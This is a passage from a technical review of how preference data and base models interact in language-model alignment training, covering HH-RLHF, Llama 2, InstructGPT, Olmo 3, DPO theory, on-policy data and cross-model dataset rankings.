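| Mixed | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 | −9.0 |

Cleaning raised the harmlessness score by 0.8 in both models. If Starling's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. Helpfulness rose less, by 0.3 for Pythia and 0.4 for LLaMA. On the mixed prompts, cleaning raised the score by 0.7 for Pythia but only 0.3 for LLaMA.

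For harmlessness, the dataset effect is larger than the base effect of 0.6. If one group had published Pythia with the cleaned data and another had published LLaMA with the original data, Pythia would have scored higher on harmlessness (−9.5 against −9.7), and readers would rightly have credited its data. LLaMA would have scored higher on helpfulness (−9.4 against −9.7), which would have made the worse dataset look better.

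The similar results on the two models make it more likely that cleaning helps in general, but the paper tested only two and reports no repeated runs. The use of Starling as judge is also a concern, because it was trained on AI feedback and its scores may reflect some of the same preferences that GPT-4 applied when it relabeled the data. Human checks confirmed that Starling's scores fit human judgment reasonably well, but the DPO comparison relied on Starling alone.

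### Llama 2-Chat's public base and private data

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) announced the release of base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the release did not include Meta's 1,418,091 human comparisons. Meta trained its reward models on these and about 1.5 million public comparisons, including Anthropic's, so outsiders can obtain roughly half of the data.

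Because the Llama 2 base model is available, a researcher can train it on a different dataset and compare the result with Llama 2-Chat. This removes the effect of the base, but the SFT data, the preference data and the recipe still differ. Meta's recipe used two reward models and five successive rounds of reinforcement learning. If a model trained on public data matched Llama 2-Chat, that would show that Meta's data weren't necessary, but if it fell short, the cause could be either the data or the recipe.

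The paper's strongest statement about data concerns SFT. Under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", Touvron and colleagues report that results notably improved when they set aside millions of third-party examples and used fewer, better ones from their own vendors, stopping at 27,540. The base model seems to have stayed the same, but the source, style and number of examples all changed, and the paper gives no scores for the comparison. They also observed that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models. Outsiders can't test either claim on the same data.

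Meta's comparison of reward models has a similar problem. Its helpfulness model predicted the human choice in 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, against 67.7% for a public reward model from the Open Assistant project. Meta built its model on a Llama 2 chat checkpoint and trained it partly on Anthropic's data, while Open Assistant used DeBERTa V3 Large, a far smaller model. The 4.3-point lead therefore reflects differences in both the base model and the data.

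In a better test from the same paper, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the comparisons, varying size and data independently. Accuracy generally rose with both and had not levelled off. Because the test was internal, it could separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model even though the data were private. It does not show how Meta's comparisons would perform against an equal number from elsewhere.

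### InstructGPT, with neither part public

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic case in which outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3 was trained with SFT on answers written by contractors, then with reinforcement learning using a reward model trained on contractors' rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the original 175B GPT-3.

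That result seems to contradict Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that the base matters most because the two teams measured different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how well an answer served the request, and a raw GPT-3 often fails to follow instructions at all. Imitation failed on tests of knowledge and coding ability, though crowdworkers had also rated the imitation models highly.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared datasets on one base model. They trained the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public instruction collections, FLAN and T0. Against their own 175B SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons, the T0 version 26.8%, and InstructGPT 73.4%. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN version 78% of the time and the T0 version 79%.

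InstructGPT's direct wins over the other two models are hard to attribute to instruction data, because InstructGPT also had preference training and the others had only SFT. Its SFT version is a better comparison, because all three SFT models shared a base and a training method. Most of the difference between them therefore probably came from their instruction data, although the number of examples was not matched. InstructGPT's further lead over its own SFT version can be credited only to preference training as a whole, because no second preference dataset was tested.

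The test favoured OpenAI's data because the test prompts came from the same kind of customer requests as the training prompts. The researchers give a similar explanation. FLAN and T0 contained mostly tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's data better fit its customers' requests, but another test could have favoured FLAN and T0.

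Outsiders can't rerun the InstructGPT experiments, but the paper gives them more evidence than a leaderboard would. OpenAI also published samples of InstructGPT's answers on public tests. Other researchers could regrade these to check the scoring, though that wouldn't show why the answers improved. They could also test the paper's explanation by training an open base model on equal amounts of academic tasks and realistic requests.

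### Controlled tests behind Olmo 3

By 2025, some open releases included what researchers need to test the effect of preference data separately from that of the base model. Delta learning, which focuses on the gap between two responses, came from tests on a single starting checkpoint and later shaped Olmo 3's preference data. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how the idea made its way into Olmo 3.

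The checkpoint, Tülu 3 8B, scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems. Llama 3 3B scored about the same, 75.7%, and a 1B model scored 44.4%. SFT on the 3B model's responses lowered the checkpoint's score to 70.3%, and SFT on the 1B model's responses lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the 3B responses as chosen and the 1B responses as rejected raised the checkpoint's score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

The starting checkpoint was the same, so the base model can't explain the 11.2-point difference between imitating the 3B responses and using them in pairs. The difference comes from changing the algorithm and adding the rejected responses. Zephyr showed the same pattern on MT-Bench, where more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered scores and DPO on the pairs raised them. In both cases, how useful the chosen responses were depended on the training recipe.

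The researchers also compared two preference datasets. The existing Tülu 3 recipe drew responses from 22 strong models and had GPT-4o judge them. A simpler recipe took the chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better. Both recipes applied DPO to the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoint, which is the right design for isolating the dataset's effect on that checkpoint.

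Building Olmo 3 itself was messier. The final preference data combined pairs chosen by model size with judged pairs, for which the team deliberately included weak models and took the worst response as the rejected one. Several teams changed their parts of the pipeline in parallel. In one case, an SFT checkpoint that scored lower than another ended up far ahead of it after DPO, so picking the starting checkpoint by score alone would have discarded the better one. The finished Olmo 3 is therefore weak evidence about its preference data, even though the smaller tests behind it are strong.

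Some flaws in the data appeared only when the models were used, and comparing average scores would not have revealed them. Models gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make things up more often in conversation, which Geng and Lambert attribute to a bias in the data towards responses of a certain length.

Releasing intermediate checkpoints lets other researchers go further than the original team. In both the study of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 and Djuhera and colleagues' trial with the 2025 dataset HelpSteer3, researchers could attribute a change to the data because they had the model from just before preference training.

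### Why developers keep models or data private

One reason developers withhold their work is the risk of misuse, which applies most clearly to models. Meta reported scores for its 34B Llama 2 models but held the models back because it had not had time to test them sufficiently for dangerous behaviour. Bai and colleagues accept that language models can do harm but argue that this is no reason to withhold alignment data. That seems too strong. Their harmlessness data mark which of two responses is more harmful, so anyone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer the harmful one. It is unclear whether this would help an attacker much more than ordinary fine-tuning.

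Privacy is a serious reason to withhold preference data when prompts come from customers, as most of InstructGPT's did. OpenAI removed personal details from the training prompts and told users that it might train on their requests, but this did not give it permission to publish them. Bai and colleagues suggest keeping alignment data separate from commercial data so that developers can share the alignment data. Privacy is a weaker reason for Meta, whose annotators wrote their own prompts.

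Commercial interest probably explains much of the rest. Collecting more than a million comparisons from paid annotators is expensive, and a competitor could use the data at once. Bai and colleagues warn that treating alignment data as a competitive advantage could make AI as a whole less safe, because researchers could not check one another's results. This is a good reason to share, but it gives an individual company little incentive to share first.

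A developer with good reasons to withhold both its preference data and its base model can still publish a comparison that holds the base model fixed, as OpenAI did in 2022, though others can't check the result.

### What a substitute base model can test

When the original base is unavailable, researchers usually train an open model on the released data instead. Write *b*\* for the unreleased base, *s* for the substitute, and *D*(*b*) for the effect of replacing dataset *d*₀ with *d*₁ in base *b*. Then

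$$D(b^*) = D(s) + \big[D(b^*) - D(s)\big]$$

The substitute gives *D*(*s*). The bracketed term is the interaction between the two bases, which nobody outside the company can measure. Testing several substitutes gives a rough idea of its size. In Liu and colleagues' results, cleaning had the same effect on harmlessness in both models, but its effect on mixed prompts differed by 0.4. The true difference from a 52B model could be much larger, since both substitutes are small.

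Checking some claims about the data requires no model training. Anyone with the data can count duplicates, look for toxic responses or ask new annotators to check the labels, and the results don't depend on the base model. A substitute base can directly test claims that extend beyond the original model. For example, an open model can test whether Anthropic's later comparisons are better for training assistants in general, because the public dataset keeps the three stages separate. A clear failure on one suitable base would refute that general claim, but not the finding that the mixture helped the 52B model.

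A few claims cannot be tested without the original base model. Nobody can work out how much of a finished model's score came from its data, because that requires the score of the same base model trained on other data. Outsiders also can't check whether the data worked especially well because related models wrote the responses, which the next section discusses. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. Their training improved the 13B and 52B models on standard tests but made smaller ones worse, and they suggest this may be partly because the data came from 52B models. They warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The models usually substituted for the original have 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is the range where Bai and colleagues' models got worse, though newer models of that size are far more capable.

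Results also depend on the substitute model's stage of training. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares HH-RLHF with BeaverTails, another safety dataset, on Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, with five random seeds per experiment. BeaverTails generally gave better results, which the paper attributes to its more informative answers, since many of the harmless responses in HH-RLHF are refusals. In one exception, DPO on BeaverTails' harmlessness pairs lowered the base model's score on a toxicity test from 1.26 to −3.70, where higher means less toxic, although it raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 1.27 to 3.52.

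The two Mistral checkpoints scored almost the same on that test at first, but training on the same preference pairs raised one score and lowered the other. Anthropic's 52B model had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant before its preference training, so an instruction-tuned checkpoint is probably the closer substitute for it. A researcher who used the plain base model instead could easily have blamed the data for a failure caused by the choice of checkpoint.

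## Why can the same preference data help one model and harm another?

Preference training adjusts the probabilities a model already gives to responses, so its result depends on their initial values. It also depends on how closely the responses in the preference pairs resemble the model's own, and on whether they are better or worse.

### The optimum depends on the starting probabilities

Training with a reward model aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

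$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, Rafailov and colleagues define a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number *Z(x)* makes them add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z(x)*, and substituting that into the sum turns the objective into

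$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β).

Suppose that every response to a prompt is either good or bad, and that good ones earn a reward 2β higher. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a good response by e², about 7.4, in any model. What this does to the probability depends on the start:

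| Good responses before | Odds before | Odds after | Good responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.075 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.85 | 64.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 66.5 | 98.5% |

The same reward adds about 6 percentage points for the model that started at 1% and 45 for the one that started at 20%. The first model would need a reward advantage of about 5.2β to reach 65%, where the second ends up. The difference is even larger on a test with two possible answers that counts only the more probable one, because the second model goes from wrong to right and the first stays wrong. This is also one reason to expect a model to keep some of its values from pretraining.

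The same data can help one model more than another without harming either. Training maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that didn't change would incur no penalty and keep its average reward, so the optimum's average reward can't be lower than the starting model's. If a score falls, either the reward doesn't match what the test measures, as when coding pairs lowered Llama's score on science questions, or training has missed the optimum.

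### How DPO can miss the optimum

DPO updates a model by following the gradient of its loss, the direction in which small changes to the parameters alter the loss fastest. With Δ again standing for the shift in a response's log-probability since the start, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_l) - \Delta(y_w)]\big)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

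The reference model appears only in the weight, while the current model also appears in the two gradients on the right. Each gradient points towards parameters that make its response more probable.

At the start, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if its chosen response is already a thousand times as probable as the rejected one. Differences between base models in the first update therefore come entirely from the gradients. Later, the weight drops to 0.27 for a pair whose margin, β[Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − Δ(*y<sub>l</sub>*)], reaches 1, and rises to 0.73 for a pair whose margin reaches −1.

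Each parameter affects many responses, so an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of others that appear in no pair. Which ones change depends on what the model learned earlier, and the DPO loss has no term that limits these changes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example. A reference model gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. If *a* and *b* are the new probabilities of A and B, the loss is log(1 + (*b*/*a*)<sup>β</sup>), which is lowest when *b* is zero. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss.

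The penalized optimum excludes this solution, because a response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability at that optimum. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training with a reward model, gets closer to the optimum because it samples new responses throughout training and applies the penalty to all of them. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probabilities of such responses unchanged, but their proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true in a neural network.

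### On-policy data

Preference pairs are on-policy for a model if both responses were sampled from that model, and off-policy otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as starting with on-policy pairs. The reference model generates two responses to each prompt, and people choose between them. Teams that use a public dataset skip this step. UltraFeedback's responses, for instance, came from many different models. When the model that generated a dataset's responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen responses first, so that the new reference model gives them a reasonable probability.

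Preference data sampled from one model has a different effect on another model. For the model that wrote the responses, the pairs compare outputs it is likely to produce, so making a rejected response less probable corrects a mistake it would have made. Another model may be so unlikely to produce either response that even a large relative change in their probabilities hardly affects what it writes. Any benefit or harm then has to come from how the training generalizes to that model's own responses. Bilibili's human-written refusals are an example of such improbable responses.

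When two models each train on preference pairs sampled from their own outputs, they follow the same procedure but use different datasets. A difference in outcome therefore combines the effects of the model and the data.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two kinds of data on several starting checkpoints. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the prompts itself. A small preference model called PairRM labeled both sets, which rules out a difference in labelers. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of the answers:

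| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT | 5.41 | 7.24 | 4.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B after SFT | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

On-policy pairs improved Llama three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. The UltraFeedback pairs raised Zephyr's score by 12.65 points and lowered Pythia's by 0.53, though a change that small on 805 prompts could easily be noise.

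The checkpoints differ in size, base model and earlier training, so the table can't show which of these matters. Training Zephyr for a second round is more informative, because it holds the base model fixed. Off-policy pairs had worked better in the first round, but after that round, more off-policy training added only 3.00 points, while on-policy training added 12.51. The order also mattered. Off-policy followed by on-policy training reached 33.28, compared with 22.22 for the opposite order.

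Sun and colleagues then trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are off-policy for Zephyr but better written and less varied than UltraFeedback's. Training on these pairs added 5.41 points when it started from the original checkpoint, almost the same as training on Zephyr's own pairs, and 8.55 points when it followed a round on UltraFeedback. Whether Zephyr wrote the responses itself therefore made little difference at first and a moderate difference later. The researchers conclude that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and later benefits more from high-quality ones.

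They also propose a test for which stage a model has reached. PairRM compares the model's own responses with those in the dataset, and if the model's own win more than half the time, on-policy data should work better. The scores were 0.62 for Llama, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, which all agree with the table. (The paper's formula gives the opposite share, but only this reading fits its decision rule.) The test was wrong for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when its score was 0.58 but off-policy pairs still added more (8.52 points against 5.46). A simpler explanation than two stages would be that a model learns more from whichever source writes better responses. This explains most of the results, but not the first round on Zephyr, where Llama's better responses helped less than UltraFeedback's more varied ones.

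On-policy data can help without replacing the rest of the dataset. Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected responses into UltraFeedback pairs at a ratio of 10%. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

### How the SFT start changed safety training

If preference data does harm because its responses are improbable under the starting model, SFT on similar responses should help. Xu and colleagues tested this with SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. One starting checkpoint was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the other was that same model after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a published model,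 and higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO from the Alpaca checkpoint made the model somewhat safer but clearly less helpful. The extra SFT added 16.4 points to the safety rate and more than made up for the loss in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller distribution shift, meaning that the model's own responses were closer to those in the preference pairs.

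But the extra SFT also taught the model to answer safely, and the comparison doesn't include the second checkpoint's score before DPO. If that score was already 60%, DPO improved this checkpoint less than it improved the Alpaca checkpoint. Including the score would separate the effect of the extra SFT from the effect of DPO. The remedy Rafailov and colleagues recommend has the same problem, since SFT on chosen responses both reduces the shift and teaches the model good answers.

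The PPO results partly support the explanation. PPO learns from responses sampled during training, so a mismatch with the dataset should matter less, and its safety rate was almost the same from both checkpoints. But that rate had little room to rise above 99.5%, and helpfulness did improve with the extra SFT. In another run, Xu and colleagues had the second checkpoint write new responses, labeled them with a reward model, and applied DPO. The safety rate was 86.7%, up from 71.8% with the original pairs, and a second round raised it to 99.7%. This comparison keeps the checkpoint fixed but changes both the responses and the labels.

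Removing pairs from SafeRLHF had effects of a similar size. With the second checkpoint, dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised safety from 71.8% to 80.8% and helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were safe as well raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. A poor result from the Alpaca checkpoint therefore reflects both the preference pairs and the checkpoint itself.

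### Influence functions

Zhang and colleagues based their estimates of what each pair is worth to a given model on influence functions. A small training step on pair *d* moves the parameters against the gradient of that pair's loss, by an amount set by the learning rate η. The loss on a separate set of validation pairs then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

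Training on a preference pair lowers the validation loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The full influence function also places the inverse Hessian, a matrix that accounts for the curvature of the loss, between the gradients. This matrix is too large to compute for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out, as others often do.

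In DPO, the gradient for each preference pair is a weight times the difference between the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight and both gradients depend on the current model, so the same pair can help one model and harm another. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens and how much it matters.

The team computed influence scores for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs in two models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, after SFT on both. They sorted the pairs into thirds by influence score, continued training on each third separately, and tested on 300 held-out pairs. Training on the lowest third raised the held-out loss. Training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it again, because the model learned some pairs very strongly at the expense of many others. Only the middle third improved results steadily, so their truncated influence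 function keeps pairs with middling scores and discards both extremes. They attribute this to noise in the validation labels, since a very high score can mean that a pair matches the noise.

Scoring those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for the 1B model on one H100. For larger models, the team replaced influence with two measures that need less compute: the pair's current DPO margin, and the drop in the pair's loss when a copy of the model trains on the validation set. Both correlate with influence early in training, but by the fifth epoch the correlation between margin and influence in Llama-3.2-1B had fallen from 0.67 to 0.06.

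Two main findings support the claim that a pair may help one model and harm another. The measures that need less compute selected different pairs for different models, and the selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. Different selections don't establish harm, though, since a pair left out for one model may only be less useful there. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because two random selections that each keep 64% of the data would share only 64% of their pairs on average.

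The other support comes from a filter that selects pairs without reference to the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to select 64% of the pairs, then compared training on those with training on all of them. On Vicuna-Bench, filtering raised the win rate over the SFT checkpoint from 73.75% to 80.31% for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 62.14% to 52.19% for Qwen3-8B-Base. However, Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about 5.5 points. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, the same filter raised Llama's win rate from 78.41% to 81.09% and left Qwen's at 63.8%, so the larger test shows a benefit for Llama but no harm to Qwen.

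Training on the discarded pairs also showed that most of them were weak rather than harmful for the two models tested. Llama-3.1-8B trained only on pairs that the less compute-intensive measures had rejected still beat its SFT checkpoint in 61–64% of comparisons on three tests. Qwen3-8B-Base did so in 55% and 58% of comparisons on two of the tests, and in 47% on the third, Vicuna-Bench.

The clearest signs of harm come from the lowest third in the two small models. Exact influence has been tried on models of 0.4 to 1 billion parameters, and a larger model may benefit from a pair that harms a small one. A direct test would train two models on pairs with positive influence in one and negative influence in the other, then check whether one improves while the other gets worse. Even if that happened, the effects could cancel over a whole dataset, so the test wouldn't settle whether dataset rankings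 change from model to model.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who report the experiments behind delta learning in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, emphasize the gap between the two responses, while Pan and colleagues emphasize the chosen response. Both could be right if the deciding factor is how strong the model is relative to the data.

A toy experiment illustrates delta learning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference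 between the paired answers and went far beyond the number of headings in either one.

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet their own formula for the optimum of DPO allows it:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub> are how often a response appears among the chosen and the rejected, assuming the two are drawn independently. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses. At the more usual β of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before rescaling. Models trained on the same data share this ratio but differ in the last factor, the reference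 model's probability for the response.

Geng and colleagues' simple recipe, which uses responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. On OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the recipe also matched that model's own preference data, with scores of 55.0 and 54.8 respectively.

Pan and colleagues used the same Tülu checkpoint, so its strength alone can't explain why they reached a different conclusion. They ranked responses with a reward model and varied the quality of the chosen responses separately from the quality gap between chosen and rejected ones. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

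The strength of the model relative to the data could still matter. Geng and colleagues tested this with 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models between 0.5B and 72B. Improving the chosen responses helped until they reached about the level of the Tülu checkpoint, and made little difference after that. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Only the two datasets that paired Qwen 72B with Qwen 32B or 14B lowered the average score. During training on them, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are far better than what the model can write, making the rejected one less probable suppresses good behaviour. If so, a stronger model might benefit from pairs that harmed this one.

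That pattern fits the proposed reconciliation, but the results of Pan and colleagues don't. SFT on their best UltraFeedback responses raised the checkpoint's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, so these responses were well above its level. Under the reconciliation, improving the chosen responses should no longer have mattered. Yet taking them from the best tier instead of the second-best, with the same rejected responses, raised the score from 30.9 to 36.5.

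Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses from the low tier to the best, scores rose by 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 6.1 on TruthfulQA and 3.4 on MMLU, but by only about 1 on GSM8K and IFEval. The AlpacaEval 2 gain would add less than one point to an average over 11 benchmarks. A reward model that ranks whole responses may also favor qualities that AlpacaEval's judge rewards but the other tests don't measure.

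"Weak" data can still be strong for some skills. Qwen 2.5 3B had almost the same average as the Tülu checkpoint, 57.5 against 57.2, but scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including 63.1 against 31.2 on MATH. Part of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from better answers. But the trained model also improved on the four benchmarks where Qwen was weaker. On IFEval, its score rose from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen scored only 64.0, which is hard to explain without the contrast. Relative strength seems to matter, but it varies by skill, so it can't be judged from one average for the model and another for the data.

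Geng and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough for exact mathematics. A classifier sorts points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Let *a*<sub>0</sub> be the cosine of that angle for the classifier in training, so that 1 is perfect. The chosen and rejected labels come from two other classifiers, with cosines *a<sub>c</sub>* and *a<sub>r</sub>*. Early training raises accuracy if

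$$\kappa = (a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) - a_0 s$$

is positive and lowers it if κ is negative. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the classifier approaches perfection. The number *s* measures how far the errors in the training signal line up with the errors that the classifier already makes.

When the gap *a<sub>c</sub>* − *a<sub>r</sub>* is 0.1 and the overlap *s* is 0.03, the labels help a classifier with a cosine of 0.5, which is right 67% of the time (κ = +0.060), but harm one with a cosine of 0.9, which is right 86% of the time (κ = −0.008). Geng and colleagues prove that such harm is rare when there are many parameters, because the errors of unrelated classifiers then hardly overlap. Language models are more closely related, since they learn from much of the same text and often from one another's answers, so their errors may overlap more.

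## Does a good dataset stay good when the base model changes?

Even if a preference pair can help one model and harm another, these effects may average out over a whole dataset, so that datasets rank in much the same order on every model. Anyone who picks data from a published comparison relies on the ranking staying the same, because their base model usually differs from the one tested. Djuhera and colleagues tested five preference datasets on Llama and Qwen and found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.9, but five datasets is a very small sample.

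Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison of SFT datasets in *OpenDataArena*. They fine-tuned the base models Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on more than 120 public datasets, one at a time, and tested the results on 22 benchmarks. They did more than 600 training runs under what they describe as uniform settings. Because all the datasets are for SFT, the findings apply to preference data only by analogy. The team planned a separate track for preference datasets, but the project's page lists later work on images, finance and the ancestry of datasets, and no preference track.

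### How closely the rankings agree

Cai and colleagues compared the ranking of datasets on Qwen2.5 with the ranking on Qwen3, using Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how far the ranks move. If *d* is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and *n* is the number of datasets, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. As an example, take five datasets from *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's follow-up. The scores are averages over four general tests, with ranks in brackets.

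| SFT dataset | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking, mathematics part | 57.7 (1) | 65.9 (1) | 0 |
| Light-R1 | 55.5 (2) | 64.9 (2) | 0 |
| MiroMind-M1 | 52.0 (3) | 64.5 (4) | 1 |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | 51.3 (4) | 59.5 (5) | 1 |
| AM-Thinking, code part | 49.9 (5) | 64.8 (3) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. If the code data had scored 0.4 points lower on Qwen3, ρ would have been 0.9. If it had scored 0.2 points higher, ρ would have been 0.4. Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny change among close scores can change ρ as much as a large one.

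For the full comparison, Cai and colleagues report these correlations:

| Tests | Correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
| General | −0.323 |
| Overall | 0.440 |

The correlations are based on 23 datasets, and the paper does not explain how the team chose them from the 120. With 23 datasets, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.41 about one time in 20. Only the mathematics and overall correlations are beyond that threshold. The other three are compatible with no relationship, so the negative correlation on the general tests is weak evidence of a reversal by itself.

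Both models also come from the same developer, so the table doesn't show whether rankings carry over to another model family. In the science domain, Cai and colleagues found that datasets that were efficient for Qwen often didn't produce similar gains for Llama.

The mathematics result is much firmer. Gao and colleagues trained both Qwen models on nine mathematics datasets and averaged the scores across nine benchmarks. The datasets ranked in the same order on both models, from LIMO at the bottom (25.2 on Qwen2.5 and 27.2 on Qwen3) to the team's own ODA-Math at the top (64.1 and 68.8).

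Contamination could produce such agreement, since training on test questions would raise any model's scores. Cai and colleagues found benchmark questions in the sources of some popular datasets. But on the four contests from 2025, which older training sets can't contain, only two of the nine datasets swap ranks, and they are less than 0.1 points apart on Qwen3. Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain most of the agreement.

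A simpler reason is that the best of the mathematics datasets scores more than twice as high as the worst, so a modest interaction with the base model can't reorder many of them. Preference datasets usually differ far less. On Llama, the best and worst of the five datasets in Djuhera and colleagues' study were 3.80 points apart.

### Why the general rankings disagree

Cai and colleagues attribute the negative correlation on the general tests to saturation. They think Qwen3 had probably learned common instruction-following patterns during pretraining or alignment, so it gained little from the datasets Qwen2.5 had learned them from.

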